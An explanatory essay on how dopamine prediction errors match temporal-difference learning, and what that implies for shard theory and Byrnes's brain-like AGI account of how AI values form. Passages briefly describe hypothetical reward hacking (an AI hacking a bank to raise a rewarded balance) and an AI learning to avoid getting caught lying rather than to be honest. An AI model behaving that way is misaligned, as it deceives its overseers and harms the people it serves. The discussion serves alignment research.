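# What shared learning rules between brains and AI say about which values form

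## What is the match between temporal-difference learning and dopamine?

Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a method by which a computer program learns to predict how much future reward it will get. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced it in the 1980s, and it remains central to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. Dopamine is a chemical messenger that certain midbrain neurons release to many other parts of the brain. In the 1990s, researchers who knew both fields noticed that the firing of these neurons closely resembles the prediction error that TD learning computes at every step. This resemblance, "the match" for short, became one of the most influential ideas in neuroscience.

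The match also comes up in arguments about AI. Some theories use the human or animal brain as a model for what AI systems will come to care about. Their proponents have an obvious reason to cite the match, since it suggests that brains and AI systems learn in similar ways. How much it supports these theories depends first on what the match consists of and how firmly researchers have established it.

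### Predicting reward

In TD learning, a reward is a number, r, that arrives at each moment and is usually zero. The reward function is whatever determines which events count as rewarding, and by how much. A programmer might write one for backgammon that gives 1 for a won game and 0 for everything else.

A state is the situation the learner is in, such as "the light has just come on". For each state the learner keeps a value estimate, V, which is its prediction of the future reward that follows from that state. Later rewards count for less than early ones. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, write the quantity that the learner is trying to estimate as a discounted sum:

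V(t) = E[ r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + … ]

Here E stands for the expected (average) amount, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that is three steps away adds about 0.73 to the present value.

A learner that wanted to check such a prediction directly would have to wait until all the rewards had come in, and remember in the meantime which predictions to correct. TD learning avoids the wait. If the predictions are right, the value of the present state should equal the reward that comes next plus the discounted value of the state that follows. Any gap between the two is an error, and the learner can compute it one step later:

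δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

In this formula s is the state the learner has just left, s′ is the state it has entered, and r is the reward it received on the way. The result, δ, is the TD error, which neuroscientists usually call the reward prediction error. The learner then moves its old estimate some way toward the new information:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The learning rate α sets how far.

Suppose a light comes on, there is a pause, and then juice worth 1 arrives. Let γ be 1 and α be 0.5, and let the estimates for the light and the pause start at zero. On the first trial, the step from light to pause produces no error, but the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, which raises the estimate for the pause to 0.5. On the second trial, the step from light to pause produces an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 before the juice arrives, and the estimate for the light rises to 0.25. The juice now produces an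 error of only 0.5. After many trials, both estimates settle at 1 and the errors at the pause and the juice disappear. The light still produces an error δ of about 1, because the learner can't predict when it will come on, so its appearance raises the prediction from roughly 0 to 1. If the juice then fails to arrive, δ is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces temporal-difference (TD) learning back to animal psychology experiments of the late 1960s, in which Leon Kamin discovered "blocking". A rat that already knows that a light means food learns almost nothing about a sound that someone later adds to the light, however often food follows the pair. Pairing alone is therefore not enough for learning; something about the outcome has to be unexpected. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this into an equation, but it worked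 trial by trial and did not represent time within a trial. Sutton and Barto then added that. TD learning thus resembled animal behavior in some ways from the start, though nobody had designed it to resemble the firing of particular cells.

### What the neurons do

Schultz and colleagues brought together recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a monkey got a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light appeared. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, when the monkey was reaching for the lever as soon as the light came on, the neurons fired at the light instead, and the juice no longer changed their activity. When the monkey made a mistake and no juice came, firing dropped well below its background rate at the moment the juice was due. These responses match the errors in the example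 above, which were +1 at unexpected juice, +1 at the light, 0 at expected juice and −1 at missing juice.

The drop is perhaps the most informative of these results. It came more than a second after the light, with nothing in between to trigger it, so the brain must keep some record of when the reward should arrive. When the experimenters delivered the juice half a second earlier or later than usual, the neurons fired in response to it again.

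These responses appeared in 55 to 80 percent of the dopamine neurons. Unpleasant puffs of air to the hand and drops of salt water in the mouth did not produce the same bursts. Schultz and colleagues also trained a TD model on a similar task, and its error signal moved from the reward to the earliest cue, much as the monkeys' bursts had. To get this result, they had to assume that the light sets off a series of internal signals, one for each moment that passes, each with its own adjustable weight. They conceded that virtually nothing was known about how the brain keeps track of time in this way, a gap that has been very important since.

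### Does the signal cause learning?

A neuron could fire in proportion to an error without anything in the brain learning from it. In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) tested whether dopamine neurons' firing causes learning. They combined blocking with optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that a laser can switch them on. Rats first learned, over 14 or 15 sessions, that a sound meant sugar water. For four more days, a lamp flashed along with the sound, and the same sugar water followed. Rats ordinarily learn little about the lamp under these conditions, because the sound already predicts the sugar water and δ is near zero.

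In one group, the laser activated dopamine neurons for one second each time the sugar arrived, which should act as a positive error signal for the rest of the brain. A second group received the same pulses between trials, and a third lacked the gene that made the neurons respond to the laser. The next day, all the rats saw the lamp alone. On the first test trial, the first group spent more time at the sugar port than either control group, so they had learned about a cue they should have ignored. The effect was not large, and across all three test trials the difference among the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

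Further tests, in which the experimenters replaced the expected sugar with water or withheld it, gave stronger results. Rats normally stop responding to the cue in these conditions, but those that received dopamine stimulation when the sugar was due kept responding for longer. Part of the difference remained a day later without any stimulation. To check whether the stimulation had merely made the sugar taste better, Steinberg and colleagues paired it with one of two flavors that the rats liked equally. The rats did not prefer that flavor afterward.

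The dopamine burst at the cue could be either a prediction error or the prediction itself, so it needed its own test. In *Causal evidence supporting the proposal that dopamine transients function as temporal difference prediction errors*, Maes, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) suppressed dopamine activity at the onset of a cue that rats already associated with reward. If the burst carried the prediction, suppressing it should make the reward surprising again and so weaken blocking. Suppression didn't affect blocking, but it eliminated second-order conditioning, in which an animal learns about a new cue because it leads to an old one. This would be expected if the burst is an error that drives learning about whatever came before it.

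What the animals learn from such a signal is less clear. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments in which rats learned from artificial bursts. Under simple TD learning, the cues should have taken on value of their own, but they did not. The rats instead learned which event followed which, even when neither event was rewarding. So there is good evidence that dopamine bursts cause learning, but weaker evidence that animals learn a value estimate from them.

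### How secure is the match?

Later teams have found the same basic pattern in other species, in other tasks and with other ways of measuring dopamine, and Dudhabhate and Costa rank it among the most replicated findings in neuroscience. A newer AI algorithm, distributional TD learning, helped to refine it. The algorithm uses a set of predictors, some optimistic and some pessimistic, that together learn the whole range of possible rewards instead of the average. *Dopamine and temporal difference learning*, by Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020) of the AI company DeepMind, describes recordings from mice in which individual dopamine cells differed in the same way, so that a reward that was better than expected for one cell was worse than expected for another. The researchers could use the cells' combined firing to reconstruct the spread of rewards that the mice had received.

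Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) directly challenged the TD account in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. They proposed that when something important happens, an animal looks back and checks whether some cue came before that event more often than expected by chance, rather than constantly forecasting reward. Dopamine then marks events whose causes are worth learning. Their model, ANCCR ("adjusted net contingency for causal relations"), reproduces most of the classic results, including blocking. They therefore devised eleven tests for which the two accounts make different predictions, and measured dopamine release in mice in the nucleus accumbens, the region where the evidence for TD errors is strongest.

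In the simplest test, mice new to the laboratory received drops of sugar water at random, on average every 12 seconds. A TD error should be largest at the first drops and shrink a little as the mice come to expect sugar in that place, but the dopamine response grew. In another test, the researchers lengthened the delay between a cue and its reward from 3 seconds to 9. Discounting should make the cue less valuable, yet the dopamine response to it did not change significantly. When the researchers stopped the rewards, the mice stopped licking in anticipation long before their dopamine response to the cue disappeared. And when the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons between the second of two cues and the reward, every mouse still learned the task, although under the TD model they tested, none should have learned it.

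These results count against TD learning only under certain assumptions about how a mouse divides its experience into states. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge this, but object that a theory free to choose any set of states can never be wrong. The reply by Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, depends on how the states are defined. Their mice learned that water followed an odor, A, 75 percent of the time. Then one group began to receive extra water without warning, while another received the same amount of extra water after a different odor. In both groups, half of all the water now followed odor A, so an animal that looked back from each reward to its possible causes would find the same statistics. Yet licking and the dopamine response to odor A both fell in the group that received extra water without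 warning. In the other group, licking did not change and the dopamine response fell less.

TD learning can explain this if the mouse also estimates value for the time between trials. At the onset of odor A, the error is γV(s′) − V(s), where s is the waiting period just before. If water may come at any moment, waiting is more valuable, so V(s) rises and the odor is less of an improvement. Announced water is always at least one odor and a delay away, so it adds less to the value of waiting. The standard TD model of the 1990s has no states for the waiting period and fails here as badly as ANCCR does. Qian and colleagues had to add these states, which might look like the freedom that Jeong and colleagues objected to. Their best answer is a neural network that received only the odors and the water as input and learned from TD errors alone. It developed similar states without anyone specifying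 them, and its errors fit the mouse data.

Specialist opinion has moved partway back toward TD learning. The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, a commentary by a researcher who favors TD models, argues that it does not and cites an experiment with mice in virtual reality. Sudden jumps toward a reward briefly raised dopamine and jumps away lowered it, as expected if the signal tracks changes in predicted value. The commentary leaves open whether TD models can account for all of Jeong and colleagues' data.

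*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* identifies a candidate mechanism for this match. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) stimulated D1 neurons, a class of neurons in the nucleus accumbens that connect to the dopamine neurons. A pulse of input first excited the dopamine neurons and then, after a short delay, inhibited them. The circuit therefore subtracts its input a moment ago from its current input, which is approximately the γV(s′) − V(s) part of the TD error. The balance between the two phases may set the discount factor. The circuit behaved this way in untrained mice, so the computation seems to be built in. Vijay Namboodiri, who originated ANCCR, told Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, that the result does not entirely rule out his model, which also involves a difference between present and previous values.

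Dudhabhate and Costa think the field is probably moving to a new paradigm, in which researchers will either significantly improve the temporal-difference (TD) framework or abandon it. Dopamine neurons vary, and many do not look like error signals. The error-signal pattern is clearest in neurons that run from the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain, to the nucleus accumbens. Some anomalies require only a small change to the TD model. For example, dopamine in the accumbens can climb steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, and a TD model produces the same climb if value rises steeply enough near the goal. Other anomalies are more serious, because dopamine neurons also respond when one reward replaces another of similar size, and dopamine supports learning even where there is no reward. One leading alternative keeps prediction errors but extends them beyond reward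 to other features of the world.

Dudhabhate and Costa also remark that dopamine signals mostly fit a simple TD model in tasks that such a model can solve. Many of the confirmations from the past thirty years come from tasks of this kind, which is a reason for caution about them. It is about as certain as anything in the study of the brain that many dopamine neurons fire in the way Schultz and colleagues described. The hypothesis that these neurons compute a TD error over reward, and nothing else, has strong support in one pathway but also has serious rivals.

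### Value estimates and values

Researchers in both fields often call V "value", which makes it easy to confuse with values in the ordinary sense. A value estimate is a prediction of how much reward will follow, so it can be accurate or inaccurate, whereas values in the ordinary sense are what an agent cares about or pursues for its own sake and aren't predictions. A monkey that has learned the lever task has a high value estimate for the light, but it may want only the juice. The size of the prediction error doesn't show what the monkey wants either. Once the juice is fully predictable, it no longer sets off a dopamine burst, but the monkey still works for it.

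The equations also take the reward, r, as given. Schultz and colleagues point out that a neural system would need access to some measure of reward before it could compute a TD error, and in engineered systems the design goals determine that measure. The bursts they recorded did not distinguish a morsel of apple from a drop of juice. The neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw told Mesa that it is still unclear how the brain sets the value of a reward.

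Value estimates may still be relevant to values. Steinberg and colleagues mention a proposal that dopamine released at a cue gives the cue some of the reward's attraction, so that the animal comes to want the cue for its own sake. If so, learning to predict reward would be one way for an animal to acquire new values, and those values would depend on what it initially finds rewarding and which cues happen to come before those rewards.

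## Which theories of AI values draw on the brain?

The best-known brain-based theory of how AI systems acquire values is shard theory, which the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner put forward in 2022. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, has developed an account tied more closely to brain anatomy, and the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone has taken up Byrnes's ideas. All four think that the genome supplies a limited set of rewards and that people learn most of what they care about from them. They draw very different conclusions about AI, partly because they have different kinds of AI in mind.

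### Shard theory

In *Shard Theory*, a series of posts on the research website Alignment Forum, Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) argue that humans are the best available evidence about alignment, the problem of building AI systems that have the goals their designers intend. People are the only general intelligences we can observe. Each of them started life without the concept of a friend or a dog and came to care about particular friends and dogs. Some process produces these values, and researchers can study it instead of guessing how an imagined AI would behave. Pope and Turner compare AI training with what one person learns in a lifetime and reject the older comparison with evolution.

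Pope gave a bolder reason to Filan (2023), who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP. Pope said the best way to align an AI is to have it form values by the same process as people, as far as possible. Pope compared this to copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the colors more accurately than a second painter could, but the painter's copy also has brushstrokes and the smell of paint, even if nobody thought to ask for them. Since nobody can list everything that matters about human values, Pope would rather repeat the process that made them than specify the result. Filan pointed out that a good camera is much easier to get than a good painter. Pope replied that the comparison fails there because deep learning (the training of large neural networks) is the only approach that produces capable AI, and it already resembles what the brain does.

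The theory makes three assumptions about the brain:

- The cortex, the outer part of the brain that handles most planning and thought, starts out close to random, much like an untrained neural network.
- The brain learns to predict its own sensory input. Researchers call this self-supervised learning, because the input itself supplies the right answers.
- The brain also does reinforcement learning, with rewards from simple circuits that the genome specifies, such as one that responds to sugar.

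The circuits in the last assumption are the innate reward circuits, which lie mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem and generate primary rewards and punishments. Pope doesn't hold the assumptions as strictly as they sound. Some brain regions have more built in than others, infants tend to look at faces, and the brain's layout and the noise in its neurons probably also affect what a person comes to value.

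Pope also relies on learned reinforcers. If a dog trainer always makes a certain sound before giving a treat, the sound eventually becomes rewarding by itself. In TD terms, the sound has acquired a high value estimate, so hearing it produces a positive prediction error that can reinforce whatever the dog did just before. This is the part of shard theory closest to the match between TD learning and dopamine.

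Pope and Turner's main example is a baby that learns to like juice. When juice reaches the baby's mouth, a hardwired circuit detects the sugar and issues a reward. The brain then strengthens the thoughts and movements that came just before, a step called credit assignment. At first this may produce only a crude habit of grabbing a juice pouch when one is in front of the baby. Meanwhile, self-supervised learning is building a model of the world in which juice pouches still exist when out of sight. Eventually the baby turns around or crawls toward a pouch it remembers and gets juice, and the reward strengthens that behavior too. Pope and Turner call the resulting collection of influences a "juice shard". It becomes active in situations like those in which it formed and favors plans that the child expects to lead to juice.

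The child comes to value juice rather than sugar detection or reward because the thoughts active when the reward came were about juice. Pope told Filan that reward is "the chisel that shapes those values". *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher, gives a social example. A friend's smile triggers a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to tell a joke. The next time the friend is nearby, the person is more likely to want their company. An adult has many shards, which often favor conflicting plans. On this theory, values are context-dependent influences on decisions, and a person need not be maximizing any single quantity.

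Pope's notion of values also covers which plans come to mind. Someone wondering how to get their mother out of a burning building thinks of firefighters carrying her out, not of an explosion that throws her body clear, although that would also get her out. Filan objected that habit and convenience also affect which plans occur to people. Pope answered that people mostly reserve the word "values" for tendencies that they and those around them endorse. For example, most programmers would accept a pill that made them better at JavaScript than at Python, but they want to remain good people.

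### What the genome can specify

In another post in the series, Turner considers which values genes could encode directly. Suppose programmers want to make an AI value trees by writing code that reads how many trees the AI believes there are. They would have to write this code before training, when nobody knows where in the network the concept of a tree will form or what it will look like. Turner thinks the same obstacle rules out an innate fear of death. If the cortex starts out nearly random, the concept of death has no predictable location, so the genome can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear. It also can't specify circuits that detect thoughts about one's family, cheating on one's partner or somebody's status. Signals from the eye are easier to detect because they travel along nerves whose position the genome fixes, so a hardwired circuit could detect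 a cute face and issue a reward.

If Turner is right, the fear of death must come from simpler innate machinery combined with learning. One could object that learned concepts settle in similar places in most brains, where a circuit could find them. Turner answers that people blind from birth also come to care about others, even though their brains have a very different layout. In August 2022 Turner saw about a 3 percent chance that the genome has access to several such kinds of thought. Turner raised this to 30 percent in October 2024 because of gradient routing, a new technique for training a neural network so that chosen knowledge ends up in a chosen part of it. If engineers can do that, evolution may have produced something similar.

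The argument leaves a large role for genes. Filan asked how it fits with the finding that twins raised apart still share many preferences. Pope starts by assuming that genes and environment matter about equally for any trait. Genes act mostly through the reward circuitry, so someone whose circuits respond strongly to sugar will probably come to love sweets. Filan then brought up religious practice, which Pope found harder to explain. Pope suggested that innate circuits might respond to something that often accompanies religion, such as awe.

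### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes starts from nearly the same premise about the cortex. He writes about "brain-like" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do everything human intelligence can and would work by the same principles as the brain. In *Two subsystems*, part of a series on the subject, Byrnes (2026) estimates that more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. This "learning subsystem" includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and its output is useless early in life. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the "steering subsystem", whose rules are mostly hardwired. Some of these rules act directly on the body, for example by producing goosebumps in the cold. Others send rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. Byrnes uses these signals to explain why people learn to seek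 status and squirrels learn to bury nuts, although the learning parts of their brains are roughly alike. Similarly, the same learning algorithm can master either chess or Go, depending on the reward and the data.

Each subsystem needs its own senses. Mice run from a dark shape that expands overhead, which may be a bird of prey. The genome can't attach this reaction to the visual cortex, because no one can know in advance which cortical neurons, if any, will come to respond to such shapes. Instead, a separate, hardwired visual area in the brainstem triggers the reaction.

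Abstract motives are harder to explain this way. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Marblestone imagines making a mistake in front of an admired scientist. The shame that follows comes in large part from the steering subsystem, which contains no representation of scientists or admiration. To explain how it can still produce shame in such a case, Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains perhaps hundreds or thousands of circuits called "Thought Assessors", each of which learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem.

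Suppose someone thinks of eating candy. The neurons active in this thought signal many assessors. The assessor for sweet tastes responds strongly because it has learned that a sweet taste usually follows such activity, while the assessor for crying does not. Together, the predictions form a scorecard that has the same format whatever the thought is about, so hardwired circuits can use it to determine whether the thought is good or bad and whether the body should react. What happens next corrects the assessors by strengthening the connections that helped predict it and weakening the rest. One assessor predicts how good a thought is overall, much like the value estimate in TD learning. Simple TD learning makes only this prediction, but Byrnes's theory needs many more.

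Laughter is one of the best-developed examples. Byrnes believes circuits in the hypothalamus trigger it when there are mild signs of danger but no other reason to think the danger is real. For a baby, that might mean tickling or peekaboo. As the child grows up, the laughter assessor learns to predict laughter from increasingly abstract situations, including jokes and awkward moments, so an innate reaction becomes attached to concepts the child did not have at birth.

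Marblestone concedes that the details of the theory are far from validated. Its main premise, that the cortex learns from scratch, is also disputed. Byrnes (2026), in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, expects strong disagreement from most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think that evolution has built specialized modules into the mind. The computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly is among those who accept the premise. If the cortex contained innate concepts in predictable places, genes could attach rewards to them directly. Turner's argument would then be much weaker, and the brain would have less need of Thought Assessors.

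### Why brain-like AI might not have human motives

In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes argues that all human motives come ultimately from the steering subsystem, including the ones people are proud of. He supports this partly with the example of MuZero, a program that Google DeepMind built to learn board games and video games. Byrnes points out that if MuZero's reward were always zero, it would act at random forever and would never start fighting for justice. His human example is high-functioning sociopaths, who can answer questions about ethics correctly but aren't motivated by ethics. Byrnes attributes this to unusual social instincts. Since these people can also be very intelligent, he concludes that intelligence doesn't require the usual social instincts.

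This is why Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to have non-human motives by default. Its developers will have to include the few drives it needs to become intelligent, probably curiosity and perhaps a tendency to pay attention to human language. They can leave out the drives behind sympathy and fairness, which nobody yet knows how to reproduce. And they will be tempted to add drives that no animal has had, such as one for increasing a company's bank balance. Rewarding the AI for a higher balance would work well until it became capable enough to raise the balance by hacking into the bank's website.

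### Training signals and the reward function

In an Asterisk essay, Marblestone divides modern AI into three ingredients. Architectures are the ways engineers connect the parts of a network. Learning rules are the procedures that turn experience and feedback into changes in the learner. Training signals, such as rewards, are the quantities that learning is meant to increase or reduce. Marblestone thinks AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have hardly explored which training signals to use, and that neuroscience may still offer surprises there.

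The essay cites the match between dopamine and TD learning as a past contribution from neuroscience, since it strengthened the case for reinforcement learning. In Marblestone's scheme, that match concerns a learning rule. He now hopes to find the signals in the brain that might make a beaver pick up sticks or a young bird follow its parents. These signals can't simply reward survival and reproduction, because an animal that had to wait for such rewards would learn too late. Evolution has instead provided intermediate rewards for things such as food, warmth, play and exploration.

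*We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that both AI and neuroscience neglect the design of reward functions. A 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be, and the rest on how to maximize it. Neuroscientists who work close to AI mostly study how the cortex and basal ganglia learn from reward, and very few study the circuits that determine what is rewarding. Byrnes thinks this is a mistake, because a tiny change to the reward function can completely change what a system learns to do. For example, DeepMind's AlphaZero learns to win a board game if it gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If a programmer swaps the two numbers, it learns to lose, even though the learning rule is exactly the same.

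Choosing a good reward function is also harder than it looks. A programmer who wants an honest AI might give it a negative reward for lying. But the reward function can only respond to detected lies, so in practice it penalizes the AI for getting caught.

Byrnes and Marblestone already trace values to the reward function. Neither argues that an AI will come to share human values just because it learns the way a brain does, and Byrnes explicitly argues against this.

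### How far human values carry over

Pope is more optimistic, because he thinks that human values are robust and that brains and deep learning have a lot in common. Both acquire most of their abilities by learning to predict, and both add a smaller amount of reinforcement learning. He told Filan about studies in which people and language models processed the same text, and a simple linear formula could predict much of the people's brain activity from the model's activity. Pope also argues that how a learner generalizes to new situations depends very heavily on its training data.

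Filan objected that brains and language models learn from very different data, so on Pope's own argument they should turn out quite different. Pope partly agreed, but said that blind and sighted people have much the same moral values, even though their experience differs greatly and humans probably didn't evolve special adaptations for blindness. The example suggests that human values can survive a large change in sensory input. But blind people presumably have the same innate social drives as everyone else, so their case doesn't show what would happen to a learner with different rewards.

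Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, agrees that the language models of the time seemed fairly nice, but explains this in a way that would not carry over to brain-like AGI. Pretraining a language model to predict human text directly makes it produce similar text, and human-like habits and desires come with that behavior. Post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant or agent, then mostly favors some of these existing patterns over others. Byrnes thinks nothing in the brain works like this. People imitate others only when they want to, so they are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone they admire does it, and less likely if they despise the skateboarder. In Byrnes's view, a brain-like AGI would learn a lot about people by watching them, but would not come to care about them unless its reward function made it do so.

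They also differ over the importance of early experience. In shard theory, a person's values depend partly on which particular experiences led to rewards. Byrnes grants that developers could choose a kind of childhood for a brain-like AGI. But he expects that it would keep learning, and that after long enough in the real world its behavior would depend on its reward function and what it found there, much as grown children settle into ways of life their parents did not choose.

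### Which AI systems the theories are about

Shard theory covers deep-learning systems, including language models. Byrnes's theory is about AI that nobody has built yet, which would learn continuously, plan with a learned model of the world and get its motives from a reward function. In these respects it would resemble MuZero more than a chatbot. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that AI far beyond human ability will be of this kind, and guesses that over 95 percent of people working on AI safety and governance instead think language models are on a smooth path toward it. Marblestone writes in Asterisk that if large enough language models turn out to be sufficient, Byrnes's model of the brain has little to offer AI safety.

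The theory may come to apply to language models, however. Developers increasingly train them with reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics problems. *Foom & Doom 2* attributes 99 percent of a language model's competence to imitation, though Byrnes calls the figure a guess and warns that it may change if such training grows. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, another of his posts, accepts that superhuman AI might come out of language-model research but maintains that it would still differ systematically from today's models.

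The relevance of Byrnes's theory therefore depends partly on what language models can do, which changes quickly. In 2025 Byrnes wrote that humans can found and run companies and language models can't. In January 2026 he set a stricter test, in which a model must found a company and grow it over several years to $1 billion in annual revenue without human intervention. That was less than a year ago, so no model has had time to complete the test. Byrnes granted that the models of the time could do some narrow parts of such a job, though people had to keep stepping in to assign tasks and keep the larger project on track.

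Byrnes also wrote in January 2026 that language models, unlike human societies, can't really work things out beyond what humans already know. He was comparing them with humanity as a whole, which developed language, science and a world economy from nothing over thousands of years. An original proof by a model counts against his claim as worded, though it is a much smaller achievement than those.

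Marblestone's essay discussing a 2025 remark by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton states that no current AI can learn fully continuously, because its knowledge is fixed after training. In November 2026, companies were still releasing their leading models as separate numbered versions, which fits that description but doesn't rule out more continuous learning inside the laboratories. If newer models get a larger share of their abilities from reinforcement learning, then by Byrnes's reasoning they rely less on imitation than those of 2025, and his argument about reward functions applies to them more directly.

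## What does the match cover, and what does it leave open?

Marblestone's distinction between learning rules and training signals resembles an older idea in cognitive science. In the 1970s David Marr, who studied vision in brains and machines, argued that nobody fully understands an information-processing system until they can describe it in several different ways. His scheme later became a standard tool for comparing minds with machines. It helps identify which features of TD learning the brain shares. It also raises the objection that brains and AI systems might have the same goal as well as the same learning method.

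### Marr's three levels

Marr's computational level concerns what a machine computes and why. One of his examples was a supermarket cash register, which adds up prices because of what people expect from a bill. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) explains that the total should not depend on the order in which items go through the checkout. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and returning an item should cancel its price. Addition meets these expectations, but multiplication does not, because a single free item would make the whole basket free.

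The algorithmic level concerns how the cash register gets its answer, including the form in which it stores numbers. It might store prices as decimal digits, add the rightmost column first and carry. A binary machine would reach the same total by different steps. The implementational level concerns the physical parts, which could be gears or transistors. A child who adds up the bill on paper may follow the same algorithm as the cash register without sharing any of its parts.

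Each of these descriptions applies to the whole machine, so Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) call them levels of analysis. In levels of organization, by contrast, the parts are at a lower level than the whole they make up.

### Reinforcement learning on the three levels

Niv and Langdon (2016) write in *Reinforcement learning with Marr* that many researchers regard reinforcement learning as the model case for Marr's scheme. At the computational level, its goal is to get as much reward as possible, which leads readily to algorithms such as TD learning. Signals in these algorithms strikingly resemble signals in the brain, which suggests that dopamine neurons and their connections implement them. Niv and Langdon nevertheless find open questions at all three of Marr's levels.

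Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, apply the scheme to DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games. DQN uses Q-learning, a form of TD learning that estimates the value of each action in each state. DQN's designers could have chosen a different algorithm for the same goal, or run the same algorithm on a different neural network.

| Level | Cash register | Brain, on the TD account | DQN |
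|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | Add up the prices | Get as much reward as possible | Get as much reward as possible |
| Algorithmic | Add column by column and carry | TD learning | Q-learning, a form of TD learning |
| Implementational | Gears or transistors | Dopamine neurons and connected regions | A neural network in software |

The brain and DQN can use closely related algorithms on entirely different machinery because the algorithms do not require a particular physical structure. Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir, in *Integrating computation into the mechanistic hierarchy in the cognitive and neural sciences*, call such models "medium-independent" because both computers and brains could run them.

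Findings about dopamine circuits therefore have limited bearing on AI. The discovery that a circuit in the nucleus accumbens subtracts its earlier input from its present input concerns where and how the brain computes a TD error. DQN computes its error in a few lines of code. If neuroscientists found that other cells carried the signal, the brain and DQN would still have as much in common.

These findings are still evidence about the algorithm. *A Primer on Reinforcement Learning in the Brain* lists both TD learning and the older Rescorla-Wagner rule as possible algorithms for conditioning. Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir point to others that adjust the probability of choosing each action without estimating its value. Different algorithms can produce similar behavior, so researchers need brain recordings to help decide among them. The dopamine experiments support TD learning in this way, but they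 provide much less evidence about the reward function.

Neuroscientists' own diagrams separate the reward function from the prediction error. Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir reproduce a pair of these diagrams, one showing the parts of a reinforcement-learning algorithm and the other showing the brain structures that may carry it out. The first also separates the reward function from the value estimates. In the second, the reward function corresponds to the hypothalamus "and other structures", while dopamine corresponds to the prediction error.

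### Do brains and AI systems share a goal?

The table has the same entry for the brain and DQN at the computational level. A defender of brain-based theories could say this is the match that matters, because if both systems maximize reward, they share a goal, and a theory of values is about goals. The "reward hypothesis" in Sutton and Barto's textbook offers some support for this view. As quoted by the philosopher Julia Haas of DeepMind, it holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of a single reward signal.

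"Maximize reward" doesn't specify what is rewarding. DQN and a thirsty monkey may both be maximizing reward, but DQN's reward comes from the score of a video game and the monkey's comes from juice, so neither is rewarded by what the other pursues.

In *Reinforcement learning*, Haas uses coffee as an example. TD learning can explain how grinding the beans gets its value from drinking the coffee, but not why drinking coffee is rewarding.

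The description is also incomplete by Marr's standards. *Marr on Computational-Level Theories* separates the "what" of a computational theory from the "why", which must explain what makes the computation appropriate to the task. People's expectations about bills provide that explanation for the cash register, but no explanation is possible for a reward maximizer until someone specifies the rewards.

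DQN's reward is easy to explain because its designers chose it to get the program to play well. Animals' rewards are harder to explain, a problem Haas describes and the researchers Juechems and Summerfield call the "paradox of reward". Nobody awards an animal points for its actions, and it has no special channel for receiving them. It gets only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and something inside it has to turn these into rewards. So even if brains and AI systems share the formal goal of maximizing reward, their rewards have different origins.

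The shared goal still implies, for instance, that a learner will come to favor steps that lead to reward over steps that don't. How much more it implies depends on what counts as reinforcement learning. In the comments on *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes says it is controversial whether the brain does reinforcement learning at all. Byrnes thinks it doesn't if the term covers only the algorithms that AI researchers currently publish under that name. The claim that it does is much safer if the term covers anything that obeys the psychologist Edward Thorndike's law of effect, by which animals tend to repeat actions that had satisfying results, but then we can infer less from it about any particular AI system.

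For language models, the shared goal is doubtful. Ku and colleagues place the training objective at the computational level, and the main objective of these models is to predict the next piece of text. They describe an experiment in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17 percent when the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. How common a number is shouldn't matter for counting, so the objective and the training text had evidently affected a task unrelated to prediction. Reinforcement learning in post-training also gives these models a reward to maximize, but their developers still have to decide what to reward.

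### Why TD learning permits any value estimates

TD learning puts almost no limit on how the blank can be filled, and a short proof makes this exact. Take an environment with a finite number of states and a learner with a fixed policy, which is its way of choosing actions. Let V be the list of its value estimates, with one number for each state. Let r be the list of average rewards for leaving each state, and let P be a table with the probability of moving from any state to any other. The estimates stop drifting when the average TD error in every state is zero. At that point,

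V = r + γPV

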